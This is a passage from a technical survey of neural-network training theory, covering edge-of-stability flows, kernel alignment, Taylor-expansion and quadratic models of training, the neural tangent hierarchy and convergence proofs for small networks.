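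### Three accounts from 2026

In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two successive weight vectors as the ends of a rod. They write exact equations for the rod's centre and for the outer product of its half-length vector with itself. Unlike the vector, this product doesn't change sign at every step, so a smooth curve can follow it. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss with curvature s, the squared half-length grows at the rate eta² s²/2 - 2, which is positive exactly when s is above 2/eta, so the threshold follows from the model without being assumed.

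They then study the loss (s/2)w² - (q/4)w⁴, with q positive, whose curvature is greatest at w = 0. If s is above 2/eta, the rod settles at a squared half-length of

(s - 2/eta)/q.

This agrees exactly with gradient descent, which can alternate between w and -w only if w² has this value. In dynamical systems theory, such a change from a stable resting point to a stable oscillation is a bifurcation. For gradient descent, the alternation is stable only while s is below 3/eta, but Rod Flow predicts stability at any larger s.

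Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the oscillation its own direction and size. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, the direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and the size obeys

dx/dt = (s - 2/eta) x,

with time now measured in steps multiplied by eta. Because the size takes time to respond, the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then rings around it. Edge Flow reproduced this in a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, while the central flow held the sharpness at the threshold from the start. Both tracked the overall course of training well.

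Marion argues that Rod Flow fails to capture self-stabilisation when the sharpness first reaches the threshold. Regis and Chewi consider the first spikes hard for any continuous model to capture, and they designed Rod Flow for the steadier stage that follows.

Edge Flow also suggests a way to prevent loss spikes. Computing it requires splitting time into short intervals. On a small network trained on 400 images, shortening these intervals removed the spike without changing how the sharpness stabilised. Starting with a larger oscillation made the spike and the overshoot smaller. Marion therefore proposes taking smaller steps around the time the sharpness reaches the threshold, or adding a little noise along the top eigenvector. The evidence so far comes from simulations of Edge Flow, not large-scale training.

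Neither model identifies a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposes one. He splits the loss into g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a flat floor, h is a gentle slope along it and ε is small. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate:

- The weights jump across the valley at every step.
- The sharpness cycles around its threshold over a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε.
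- The centre moves along the valley over a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

Making ε 100 times smaller therefore makes each sharpness cycle 10 times longer and movement along the valley 100 times slower. As ε approaches zero, the centre follows the central flow, and the feedback loop described by Damian and colleagues appears as a correction of size √ε. Shrinking the step size instead would not give this limit, because the threshold would rise until the sharpness could no longer reach it, and the edge of stability would disappear.

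Berthier's derivation is formal and does not prove that the approximation converges. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/eta. He gives an example in which this assumption fails because h does not push the weights sideways. The oscillation becomes vanishingly small before the sharpness reaches the threshold. By the time the oscillation has grown back, the sharpness is so far above the threshold that the correction is very large and training diverges. He conjectures that some sideways disturbance is necessary, though noise or rounding errors may be enough. Marion's simulations similarly keep the oscillation above a small minimum size.

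The same analysis explains why fluctuations persist when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. At any moment the weights oscillate along a single line. Holding two eigenvalues at the threshold generally requires an average force that oscillation along one fixed line cannot produce, so the direction has to keep changing. In a two-hidden-layer network, Berthier saw the fluctuations shrink while one eigenvalue was at the threshold and grow when a second reached it, as expected. It is less clear why they shrink when only one eigenvalue is there, because in his simplest example they can shrink or grow depending on the shape of the valley.

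| Model | What it follows | What holds the sharpness near 2/eta | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Centre and average size of the oscillation | An imposed constraint | Misses the first overshoot |
| Rod Flow | Centre and extent of the oscillation | Averaged gradients at the two ends | Inaccurate when the sharpness first reaches the threshold |
| Edge Flow | Centre, direction and size of the oscillation | A feedback loop | Follows only one direction at a time |
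| Berthier's expansion | Centre, with the feedback loop as a correction | A constraint in the limit, a feedback loop in the correction | Requires a steep valley and has no convergence proof |

In Berthier's comparison, the newer flows are at best slightly more accurate than the central flow, because they often get the size or timing of the sharpness cycles wrong. None of the three accounts explains why ordinary descent raises the sharpness. Berthier assumes a valley shaped so that it does, and he considers the origin of such valleys in deep learning largely an open problem.

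### Momentum, random batches and adaptive methods

Momentum changes the threshold. For step size eta and a fraction b of the previous step carried over, Cohen and colleagues give it as (2 + 2b)/eta for ordinary momentum and (2 + 2b)/((1 + 2b) eta) for Nesterov's version, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. With b = 0.9 and eta = 0.01, these are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to each method's threshold and levelled off there.

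The pattern is less regular when training uses random batches. Large batches give much the same result as the full dataset, but smaller ones keep the sharpness lower, and no known formula predicts the sharpness from the step size and batch size. In one run with cross-entropy loss and batches of eight images, the sharpness fell during most of training. The drop began when training accuracy was only 66 per cent, so confident predictions were probably not the cause.

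For adaptive methods such as RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, the relevant curvature is again that of the rescaled Hessian. Oscillations make the gradients larger, which shortens the steps and helps restore stability. The central-flow study by Cohen and colleagues found that adaptive methods also drift towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps. Its equations predicted smoothed loss curves for both RMSProp and gradient descent. These results are for full-batch training, and there is still no equivalent theory for random batches.

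### The kernel turns towards the targets

The threshold limits the kernel's largest eigenvalue, but the eigenvectors can still rotate. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well the kernel matches the targets by

y^T K y/(‖y‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the Frobenius norm. This alignment equals 1 if the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along the targets. With high alignment, much of the target vector lies along the top eigenvectors, where the prediction equation reduces errors fastest. A frozen kernel has constant alignment.

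A four-layer network was trained with squared loss on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Runs with larger step sizes had better-aligned kernels at about the same loss. In a run with a step size of 0.1, the alignment improved mostly while the sharpness was falling.

| Training steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment per step |
|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.0003 |
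| 96–102 | falling | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rising | -0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.0065 |

A vision transformer showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its alignment rose by a total of 0.021 over three falling phases and fell by 0.010 over the three rising phases between and after them.

Jiang and colleagues also examined a two-layer linear network, in which larger step sizes aligned the targets more closely with the leading eigenvectors but left the relative sizes of the eigenvalues almost unchanged. The alignment must therefore have risen because the eigenvectors turned, not because the top eigenvalue shrank relative to the others.

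To test whether falling sharpness causes the improvement, they used the central flow, which includes the sharpness penalty as an explicit term. Adding this penalty to gradient flow increased the alignment. They also analysed the two-layer linear network mathematically and found that, under special assumptions about the data and the early weights, the phase of falling sharpness contributes to the shift.

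Better alignment might help explain why large steps can improve results on new data. A generalisation bound by Arora and colleagues depends on y^T K^(-1) y, which is smaller when the targets lie along the kernel's top eigenvectors. In the experiments, a normalised version of this quantity dropped suddenly as the sharpness fell, and larger steps produced larger drops. But the bound was derived for wide networks with a nearly constant kernel, so it doesn't directly cover networks whose kernel rotates during training.

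Zhu and colleagues had linked catapults to a different kind of alignment, between the input directions that matter to the network and those that matter to the true function. On the two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues found that large steps and falling sharpness were much more strongly associated with kernel alignment than with this input-based measure.

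## How closely do linear and quadratic approximations match real training?

Catapults, the feedback loop at the stability threshold and the rotation of the kernel all depend on the model Hessian, which linearisation removes when the loss is squared error. An obvious fix is to add back the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, then the third, and so on. Several groups have trained these truncated models alongside the original networks to see how much the results differ.

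The three-weight network u = abc shows what each order contributes. Suppose it starts at a = b = c = 0.5 with a target of 1. By symmetry, gradient flow changes all three weights by the same amount d, and the prediction is

u = 0.125 + 0.75d + 1.5d² + d³.

The linearised model keeps the first two terms, and the quadratic model keeps the first three.

| Model | Change in each weight | Initial kernel | Final kernel |
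|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Second order | 0.55 | 0.19 | 1.94 |
| Third order (exact) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 3.00 |

Because the linearised model's kernel stays fixed at its initial value, its weights must move more than twice as far as the real network's. Adding the quadratic term recovers about 62 per cent of the kernel's growth. The third-order expansion is exact in this example, but the expansion of a typical deep network has infinitely many terms, and the first few may not be enough.

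### Where the linearised model matches

Lee and colleagues proved that the outputs of a wide network and its linearised version stay within order 1/√m of each other throughout training on squared loss, if the step size is below their limit. Their 2019 experiments showed close agreement in three quite different set-ups.

| Network | Training data | Step size | Quantities that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
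| 5 hidden ReLU layers of 2,048 neurons | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | 0.01 | outputs, individual weights, loss |
| 3 hidden tanh layers of 8,192 neurons | 128 examples | 0.5 | mean and spread of outputs over 100 networks |
| Wide ResNet with 1,024 channels | all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | 1.0, with momentum 0.9 and batches of 8 | outputs, loss, accuracy |

The step sizes look large because these networks used the NTK scaling. Dividing a step size by the network's width gives its equivalent under the standard scaling, so the Wide ResNet's 1.0 corresponds to roughly 0.001. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the steps small enough for training to resemble gradient flow. They also chose networks that were wide for the amount of data, since the gap between the two models shrank with width and grew with the number of examples.

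Agreement was less reliable with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Squared loss moves both models' outputs towards the same targets, so early differences tend to disappear. With cross-entropy, some outputs keep growing indefinitely. On the full MNIST dataset, the gap between the models grew much larger late in training if they had already diverged before this steady growth began.

A network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. In a network of width m, the random starting weights make the initial kernel differ from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√m, whereas training changed the initial kernel by an amount closer to 1/m. At a width of 10,000, these amounts are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

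Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, pointed out that the settings used to force this agreement also made the networks less accurate. The highest documented accuracy of a finite linearised network on CIFAR-10 was then about 65 per cent, reported by Lee and colleagues, and the real network trained under the same settings reached only about 70 per cent. With ordinary settings, a network could exceed 90 per cent. The close match still shows that the theory describes real, finite networks when its conditions hold.

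### The first few epochs

Under ordinary settings, the kernel changes fastest at the start of training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They measured the difference between kernels at different times as one minus their cosine similarity, which ignores the kernels' size. The kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs, then more slowly at a roughly constant rate. The pattern was the same when the step size never dropped, so a shrinking step size did not cause the slowdown.

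They then asked how soon a frozen kernel becomes good enough. They trained the real network up to some epoch, linearised it at the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearised model from there on. Starting the linearised stage after 3 or 4 epochs, instead of at initialisation, cut the error to a third or less. Starting it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as all 200 epochs of ordinary training. (They stopped each linearised run at its lowest test error, which flatters the result somewhat.)

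Fort and colleagues tested whether linearising at the start did poorly because it omits curvature or because ordinary training takes large steps. They trained the real network with a very small step size, starting from the same weights as its linearised version. When those weights came from the first few epochs, the real network still did better. With weights from later epochs, the two did about equally well. So small steps alone do not make the initial linearisation accurate for a network of this size, and the missing curvature matters most in the first few epochs.

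The same early period determines which region of low loss the network ends up in. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies on different random batches. When they made the copies at the very beginning, the error rose along the straight line between the two final weight vectors, but this barrier had almost vanished when they made them after two to five epochs. The barrier, the kernel's rate of change and the real network's advantage at small step sizes fell together.

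A frozen kernel can therefore describe much of a long training run, but only if it is taken after several epochs of non-linear training. The convergence proofs use the initial kernel, and Fort and colleagues' results don't show how to compute the later kernel without first training the network.

### Which tasks favour the linearised model?

The initial kernel is still useful for predicting which tasks are hard. Suppose the initial outputs are zero. The shortest change in the weights that makes the linearised model fit the targets y has squared length

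y^T K(0)^(-1) y = sum over i of (v_i · y)²/lambda_i,

where v_i and lambda_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the initial kernel. If the targets lie along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, the weights have to travel far, which gives the curvature that linearisation ignores more room to act.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by labelling each CIFAR-10 image with the sign of its entry in a chosen eigenvector of the initial kernel. They trained a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet, the larger ResNet-18 and the linearised version of each for 100 epochs. They used logistic loss, a momentum of 0.9 and a step size that decayed from 0.05.

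Accuracy on held-out images fell as the eigenvalue decreased, for both real and linearised networks. ResNet-18 also needed more steps and moved its weights farther. The linearised models therefore ranked the tasks correctly, but they were more accurate than the real networks.

In a second set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a plane the input lay. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the kernel to predict which planes would be easy to learn. The order of difficulty for convolutional networks again matched the prediction, but this time the networks clearly outperformed their linearised versions. A kernel can therefore predict the relative difficulty of tasks correctly but give little information about how accurate the real network will be.

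On a more natural task, separating five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the real networks' advantage appeared mainly on larger training sets. With few examples, the networks could fit the data without moving far from their starting weights, so their linearised versions performed almost as well.

The kernel's rotation during training explains how a real network can do worse than its linearised version. As LeNet learned to separate the two groups of classes, the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors became more aligned with the label vector. This speeds up fitting, and it helped some models on that task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on labels from the 400th eigenvector, along with two linearised models, one using the network's kernel from before training and the other its kernel from after. The model with the later kernel fitted the training labels much faster, but its test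 accuracy was far lower and close to that of the real network. The kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that did not carry over to new images.

This result complicates the link Jiang and colleagues suggested between kernel alignment and better generalisation. Strong alignment between a kernel and the training labels may reflect either a useful pattern or overfitting, and measuring alignment only on training examples cannot distinguish the two.

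### Adding the second, third and fourth orders

Bai and colleagues compared expansions up to fourth order under ordinary training conditions. They used two four-layer convolutional networks (CNNs) and two 16-layer Wide ResNets, with the standard scaling and cross-entropy loss. For each network, they considered four step sizes between 0.01 and about 0.32 and chose the largest at which the real network trained stably. This was about 0.03 for both Wide ResNets. They cut the step size tenfold twice during training. Each expansion started from the same weights as the real network and used the same settings, batches and image augmentation.

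The expansion only needs derivatives along one direction, the current displacement from the starting weights. Software can compute these by differentiating repeatedly along that direction, without building the full model Hessian. The larger CNN has 7.1 million weights, so the model Hessian of a single output has about 5 × 10^13 entries and would be impossible to store.

The test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

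| Model | CNN, 128 channels | CNN, 512 channels | Smaller Wide ResNet | Larger Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 41.3% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 55.3% |
| Second order | 61.6% | 70.1% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| Third order | 69.3% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| Fourth order | 71.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| Real network | 81.6% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 91.7% |

At practical widths, adding a quadratic term to the linearised model brings it much closer to the real network than making the network several times wider. The quadratic term closes 41 to 57 per cent of the gap between the linearised and real networks, while widening the CNN fourfold only reduces the linearised model's shortfall from 40 to 37 points.

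The higher-order models also tracked training more closely. For the smaller CNN, Bai and colleagues found that the changes in the third- and fourth-order models' outputs on test images since the start of training kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the changes in the real network's outputs. The fourth-order model also reproduced how far each layer moved, which the linearised model did not.

However, the gains shrink quickly. For the larger CNN, they are 21.1, 5.2 and 0.9 points. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, adding every remaining order would still leave the four models roughly 9 to 12 points short of the real networks. A Taylor polynomial is only guaranteed to be accurate near its expansion point, and large steps move the weights far from it. Bai and colleagues note that, for this reason, improvement at higher orders was not certain.

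Their theorem applies to a two-layer network with a smooth activation, the NTK scaling and squared loss, trained by gradient flow rather than the large steps used in the experiments. Over any fixed length of time, the gap between the real network and the order-k model is at most of order m^(-k/2), where m is the width. At a width of 10,000, the bound is 0.01 for the linearised model and 0.0001 for the quadratic one, up to constant factors.

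### How the kernel of a quadratic model moves

Let d = w - w(0) be the displacement from the starting weights. The quadratic model of prediction i is

q_i(w) = u_i(w(0)) + ∇u_i(w(0)) · d + (1/2) d^T H_i d,

where H_i is the model Hessian at the starting weights and never changes. The gradient ∇q_i = ∇u_i(w(0)) + H_i d now depends on the weights, so the kernel does too. Write g for the gradient of the loss. One step of gradient descent changes each prediction by exactly

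-eta ∇q_i · g + (eta²/2) g^T H_i g

and each kernel entry by exactly

-eta (g^T H_i ∇q_j + g^T H_j ∇q_i) + eta² g^T H_i H_j g.

In the linearised model, only the first term of the first line remains. The terms in eta² are negligible for small steps. For a single training example, the eta² term in the kernel equation is eta² times the squared length of H_i g, so it can only increase the kernel. The kernel shrinks during a catapult because the other term is negative and larger in magnitude.

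The wide two-weight network behind the catapult equations is quadratic in its weights, so its quadratic model is exact. *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to the quadratic models of two-layer ReLU networks. Multiplying out the expansion shows that each of these models is the original network with every neuron's on or off state for each input fixed at its initial value. The quadratic model therefore keeps the interaction between the two layers and omits only the switching of neurons on or off during training.

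For one training example and a step size between 2/K(0) and 4/K(0), Zhu and colleagues proved that the quadratic model goes through a catapult. Its loss rises to at least the order of

m (eta K(0) - 2)²/log m

and then falls back to order 1. With several one-dimensional inputs, the kernel has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, one for positive and one for negative inputs, and each has its own threshold. In a test with 128 inputs and a width of 5,000, these thresholds were step sizes of 0.37 and 0.39. Below 0.37 the kernel barely changed, between the two thresholds only the larger eigenvalue fell, and above 0.39 both fell. A real ReLU network on the same kind of data behaved almost identically. A catapult therefore requires a non-zero model Hessian, but not one that changes during training.

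Zhu and colleagues also compared test losses on small subsets of image, speech and text data, with 128 or 256 training examples each, because training quadratic models takes a lot of computation. They used squared loss, fully connected networks of width 5,000 and convolutional networks of width 1,000, and compared the best test loss reached at any point in each run. At step sizes below the stability threshold, the real, quadratic and linearised models had nearly the same test loss. Above it, the linearised model diverged, while the other two reached lower test losses than they had at any smaller step size. These results support the quadratic model as a description of large-step training for shallow networks on little data, a much easier case than the networks Bai and colleagues tested.

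### Sharpening in quadratic models

Quadratic models can also settle at the edge of stability. The earlier formula for the gradient of the sharpness has three terms, and only one of them involves changes in the model Hessian. The other two remain in a quadratic model, so oscillations can still reduce the sharpness.

Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, found an example with only two weights. Take the prediction

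u = (a² - εb²)/2

with target 0, where ε is a small positive number. One step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 - eta u and b by 1 + ε eta u. If u starts out negative, a grows, and the kernel a² + ε²b² grows with it. The error is zero where a² = εb². If the kernel there exceeds 2/eta, a overshoots this point and then swings back and forth around it.

If a returns to the same value after two steps, the factors that multiply it in those steps must have a product of 1. The errors then add up to about -eta u² instead of zero, so the slow weight b shrinks by a fraction of about ε(eta u)² over the two steps. A smaller b means the nearest solution is less sharp, so the swings gradually carry the weights towards flatter solutions. The swings die out once the kernel is just below the threshold, at about (2 - ε/2)/eta. For ε = 0.005 and a step size of 0.01, this is 199.75, compared with a threshold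 of 200.

The effect depends on the difference in speed between the two weights. If ε is 1, the model is the network u = ab in rotated coordinates, and the catapult equations rule out any climb to the threshold.

Agarwala and colleagues also studied larger quadratic models with entirely random coefficients. On average, the kernel's largest eigenvalue starts with zero rate of change but accelerates upwards, more strongly when the initial errors are larger. For a middle range of initial errors, training ended with the eigenvalue close to 2/eta. These models have no layers or activation functions, so sharpening and the edge of stability are not unique to neural networks.

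To see how much of this applies to a real network, they repeated the experiment by Cohen and colleagues with a tanh network, squared loss and a step size of 0.01. The largest kernel eigenvalue lambda crossed the threshold several times, while the second stayed below it. Let z be the error along the top eigenvector. If the kernel alone determined its change over two steps, that change would be

((1 - eta lambda)² - 1) z, or about 2(eta lambda - 2) z near the threshold.

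The measurements matched this formula closely. The part of the model Hessian that acts on the top eigenvector hardly changed between steps 3,200 and 3,900, as a quadratic model assumes. Its effect on z was small while the sharpness rose, but became as large as the kernel's effect just before the sharpness first fell.

A direct comparison by Agarwala and colleagues was less favourable. They trained the full quadratic expansion of a smaller network on two CIFAR-10 classes. The expansion at the starting weights matched the real network's largest kernel eigenvalue early on but missed the later sharpening. An expansion taken closer to the threshold captured the first crossing but soon got the size and timing of the oscillations wrong. In both this expansion and the real network, the eigenvalue eventually alternated steadily around the threshold, averaging slightly below it. The quadratic model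 thus includes the mechanism that keeps the eigenvalue near the threshold, but a single expansion is accurate for only a limited part of training.

### The neural tangent hierarchy

Another way to go beyond a frozen kernel is to keep following predictions instead of weights and add equations for the kernel. Under gradient flow, the earlier formula for the kernel's change can be written as

dK_ij/dt = -(sum over k of K3_ijk r_k),

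with

K3_ijk = ∇u_k^T H_i ∇u_j + ∇u_k^T H_j ∇u_i.

K3 is a third-order kernel, with one entry for each triple of training examples. It also changes as the weights move, at a rate given by a fourth-order kernel K4 that contains third derivatives of the outputs. K4 changes at a rate given by K5, and so on. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* calls this infinite system the neural tangent hierarchy.

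The hierarchy is exact but cannot be solved directly, because every equation introduces a new unknown. However, when the network width m is large, the higher kernels are small at the start of training. K3 and K4 are at most of order 1/m, and K5 and K6 are at most of order 1/m², up to logarithmic factors. One can therefore fix the kernel of some order p at its initial value and solve the remaining finite system. Choosing p = 2 gives the ordinary frozen kernel.

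The wide two-weight network shows why it is better to stop at an even order. For a single example, its higher kernels are K3 = 4u/m and K4 = 4K/m. If u starts at 0, K starts at 2 and the target is 1, then K3 starts at zero, and freezing it keeps K at 2 throughout training. Freezing K4 at 8/m instead lets K3 grow with the prediction, and K rises by about 1/m. At a width of 100, this approximation gives an increase of 0.01, compared with the exact increase of 0.00998.

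This example also shows that the truncated hierarchy differs from a quadratic model. The quadratic model freezes the model Hessian but lets the gradients in K3 change, and it is exact for this network. The truncated hierarchy freezes K3, so it captures none of the kernel's growth.

For deep networks of width m with smooth activations, truncating at an even order p gives a prediction error of at most order m^(-p/2), multiplied by factors that grow with time and the number of examples, n. Going from p = 2 to p = 4 therefore improves the dependence on width from 1/m to 1/m². The same estimates prove that the kernel changes at a rate of order 1/m, which Lee and colleagues had seen in experiments but could only bound by 1/√m. They also lower the width needed for convergence under gradient flow to order n³, from order n⁴ in the deep-network proof by Du and colleagues.

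Truncating the hierarchy lets us calculate how a kernel evolves, with a guaranteed error bound, without tracking the weights during training. But the computation grows steeply, because with 1,000 examples K has a million entries, K3 a billion and K4 a trillion. The bound also holds only for a limited training time, which increases with width. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is 1, training on 1,000 examples takes roughly a thousand times longer, and the bound covers that time only if each layer has about a billion neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hierarchy is mainly useful for proofs about small departures from a constant kernel.

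### When the quadratic term dominates

In all these models, the quadratic term corrects a linear one. Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, instead removed most of the linear term and studied training driven by the quadratic one. Their starting point is a two-layer network with a smooth activation σ and fixed output signs s_p:

u = (1/√m)[s_1 σ((w_1 + d_1) · x) + ... + s_m σ((w_m + d_m) · x)].

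Here w_p is the random starting vector of neuron p and d_p is its displacement. In the constant-kernel regime, displacements are of order 1/√m. The linear terms of the m neurons then add up to order 1, and the quadratic terms to order 1/√m.

Bai and Lee allow larger displacements, of order m^(-1/4), which raises the quadratic part to order 1. This alone would raise the linear part to order m^(1/4), so they multiply each displacement by a random sign and average the loss over the signs. The linear contributions then largely cancel, leaving a total of order m^(-1/4), while the quadratic contributions don't change because squaring removes the sign. At a width of 10,000, the linear part is about 0.1 and the quadratic part about 1.

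The resulting loss is not convex, but it has a good landscape. To see why, consider the quadratic part alone, with squared loss and initial outputs of zero. Suppose that displacements D* fit all the targets y, and that training is at a stationary point D with outputs u and residual r = u - y. Scaling D slightly leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so r · u = 0. Substituting u = y + r gives r · y = -‖r‖².

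Now move from D in the direction of D*, with a random sign for each neuron. Because D* fits the targets, the second derivative of the loss along this direction is, on average over the signs,

2 r · y + (cross terms) = -2‖r‖² + (cross terms) = -4L + (cross terms).

The cross terms combine displacements from D and D*. For each example, they are the square of a sum of m contributions, each of size 1/m with a random sign, so their average over the signs is only about 1/m. In a wide network, the average second derivative is therefore negative unless the loss is close to zero. At least one choice of signs gives a second derivative no larger than this average, so every stationary point with substantial loss is a strict saddle.

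Bai and Lee add a penalty on large displacements, which stops a few neurons from dominating the sums. Optimisation methods that can escape strict saddles then reach a low loss. Bai and Lee also show that these models can learn certain simple functions from fewer examples than the linearised model needs, and they extend the construction to higher-order terms.

This is the same kind of result as earlier landscape analyses, but it applies to a network far enough from its linearised version that the loss has real saddles. It proves that a Taylor expansion can yield a guarantee even when the loss is not nearly convex. The guarantee requires a modified training procedure, because ordinary gradient descent does not average over random signs and has no mechanism for suppressing the linear term.

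### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained model on a new task, is a natural candidate for linearisation because the starting kernel is no longer random. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued in 2021 that a trained network's kernel should suit new tasks that resemble the old one. The targets of such tasks lie mostly along eigenvectors of the kernel with large eigenvalues, so the weights need to move only a little.

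If the initial error has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the weights of the linearised model have to move a distance of 1, compared with only 0.1 if the eigenvalue is 100. For the same bound on the model Hessian, the bound on the linearisation error is proportional to the square of this distance, so it is 100 times smaller in the second case.

The results of Fort and colleagues are consistent with this argument, because linearisation worked well once ResNet-20 had trained for long enough. But they kept training on the same task and data. If a new task needs features that the old one did not, its targets can lie along eigenvectors of the kernel with small eigenvalues. The ResNet-18 experiment with artificial labels also shows that a trained kernel can fit labels quickly and still generalise badly.

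These studies used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, so they do not show that fine-tuning a large language model is close to linear. Fine-tuning often uses Adam, which rescales the gradients and so replaces K with a different kernel, and a large model does not necessarily have a small model Hessian after pretraining. The lazy-training criterion of Chizat and colleagues is a starting point for checking individual cases, since it applies at pretrained weights as well as at random ones. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model may be close to linear on one task but not on another, because each task starts with a different error.

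## How can gradient descent succeed far from its starting point?

Linearisation is least useful when training starts from very small weights. If the two-weight network u = ab starts at a = b = 0.001 with a target of 1, its kernel grows a millionfold during training, from 0.000002 to 2. Gradient flow brings the prediction to 0.99 at about time 9. The model linearised at the start would take until time 2.3 million, and its weights would move a distance of about 700 instead of 1.4. A convergence proof for this kind of training has to show in some other way that the gradient can't vanish while an error remains.

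### A two-neuron network that learns a linear function

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, give such a proof for the network

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) - a_2 max(0, w_2·x),

with both layers training and a_1 and a_2 positive. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, and the target is a linear function y = q·x. (Let q have length 1 to keep the numbers simple.) Since z = max(0, z) - max(0, -z), the network fits the target exactly when a_1w_1 = q and a_2w_2 = -q.

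Gradient descent can also get stuck. Suppose a_1w_1 = (c + 1)q and a_2w_2 = cq for some positive c. When q·x is positive, both neurons are active and the difference of their outputs is q·x, which is correct. When q·x is negative, neither is active and the output is zero. All the errors are on inputs that activate no neuron, which contribute nothing to the gradient. The average loss is 1/4, half that of a network that always outputs zero. There is one such point for every positive c, and a mirror-image family for c below -1.

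These points are saddles, but not strict ones. With output weights of 1 and c = 1, the weight vectors are 2q and q. Shifting both sideways by a small distance ε changes the loss from 0.25 to about 0.25 - 0.013ε³, so a shift of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.000013. Because there is no ε² term, the Hessian has no downward curvature. In one run, Tinaz and colleagues fixed the output weights and started both weight vectors near 1.5q, and gradient descent stalled at such a saddle.

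From small random weights, however, gradient descent reaches the global minimum with high probability. The proof follows it through three phases.

**Alignment.** At first the output is almost zero, so the residual is about -q·x. Each neuron is active on half of the inputs, and averaging over that half gives a step of about (eta a_1/2)q for w_1 and -(eta a_2/2)q for w_2. The other contributions to each step are much smaller while the weights are tiny. After on the order of 1/eta steps, w_1 is within 9 degrees of q, and w_2 is within 9 degrees of -q.

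In the growth phase, the weights point in the right direction but are still small. The output weight a_1 and the length of w_1 behave like the two weights in u = ab: each grows at a rate proportional to the other. Growth is exponential, so starting ten times smaller only adds a fixed number of steps.

**Refinement.** Whenever the angle between w_1 and w_2 exceeds 90 degrees, the average loss over all Gaussian inputs satisfies

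‖∇L‖² ≥ 0.05 min(a_1², a_2²) L.

This inequality is the PL* condition, except that its constant depends on the output weights. While those weights are tiny, it guarantees almost no progress, so they have to grow first. At the saddles, w_1 and w_2 point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero and the inequality doesn't apply. The proof therefore relies on the two vectors continuing to point in different directions, whereas the kernel proof relies on the weights staying close to their starting values.

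The number of training examples only has to be a constant multiple of d, and gradient descent reuses the same examples at every step. The network has 2d + 2 weights, so K is singular when there are more examples than weights, and the kernel theorem cannot apply. The result holds only for linear targets, and a network this small could not fit arbitrary labels.

The theorem also assumes that the output weights start with opposite signs. When Tinaz and colleagues drew the signs at random, training got stuck only if both were the same, which happens half the time. If both output weights stay positive, the network can't output a negative number, so the best it can do is max(0, q·x), which again has a loss of 1/4. With k neurons, the probability that all signs agree is 2^(1-k), or 1/8 for four neurons and 1/512 for ten. Extra width therefore helps by making bad starts rare, which doesn't require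 a steady kernel. In an experiment with four neurons, a case the proof does not yet cover, the individual weight vectors no longer lined up with q or -q, but their sums over neurons with the same output sign did.

Tinaz and colleagues explain that linearisation could not have given their result because it assumes that the weights stay near their starting values. It therefore cannot describe a path around bad stationary points or show that the neurons turn towards q.

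### Escaping strict saddles

The two-neuron proof is specific to one network, while theorems on strict saddles cover smooth losses in general but guarantee less. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, assume that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most ℓ times that distance. They prove that gradient descent with a random start and a step size below 1/ℓ has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle.

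At a strict saddle, some Hessian eigenvalue h is negative, so the factor 1 - eta h is above 1 and the displacement along that eigenvector grows at every step unless it is zero. In the two-weight network, only starts on the line b = -a lead to the saddle at the origin. In general, the starts near a saddle that converge to it form a thin, possibly curved set. A step size below 1/ℓ makes every gradient descent step smoothly invertible, so the earlier points that lead into this set also have probability zero.

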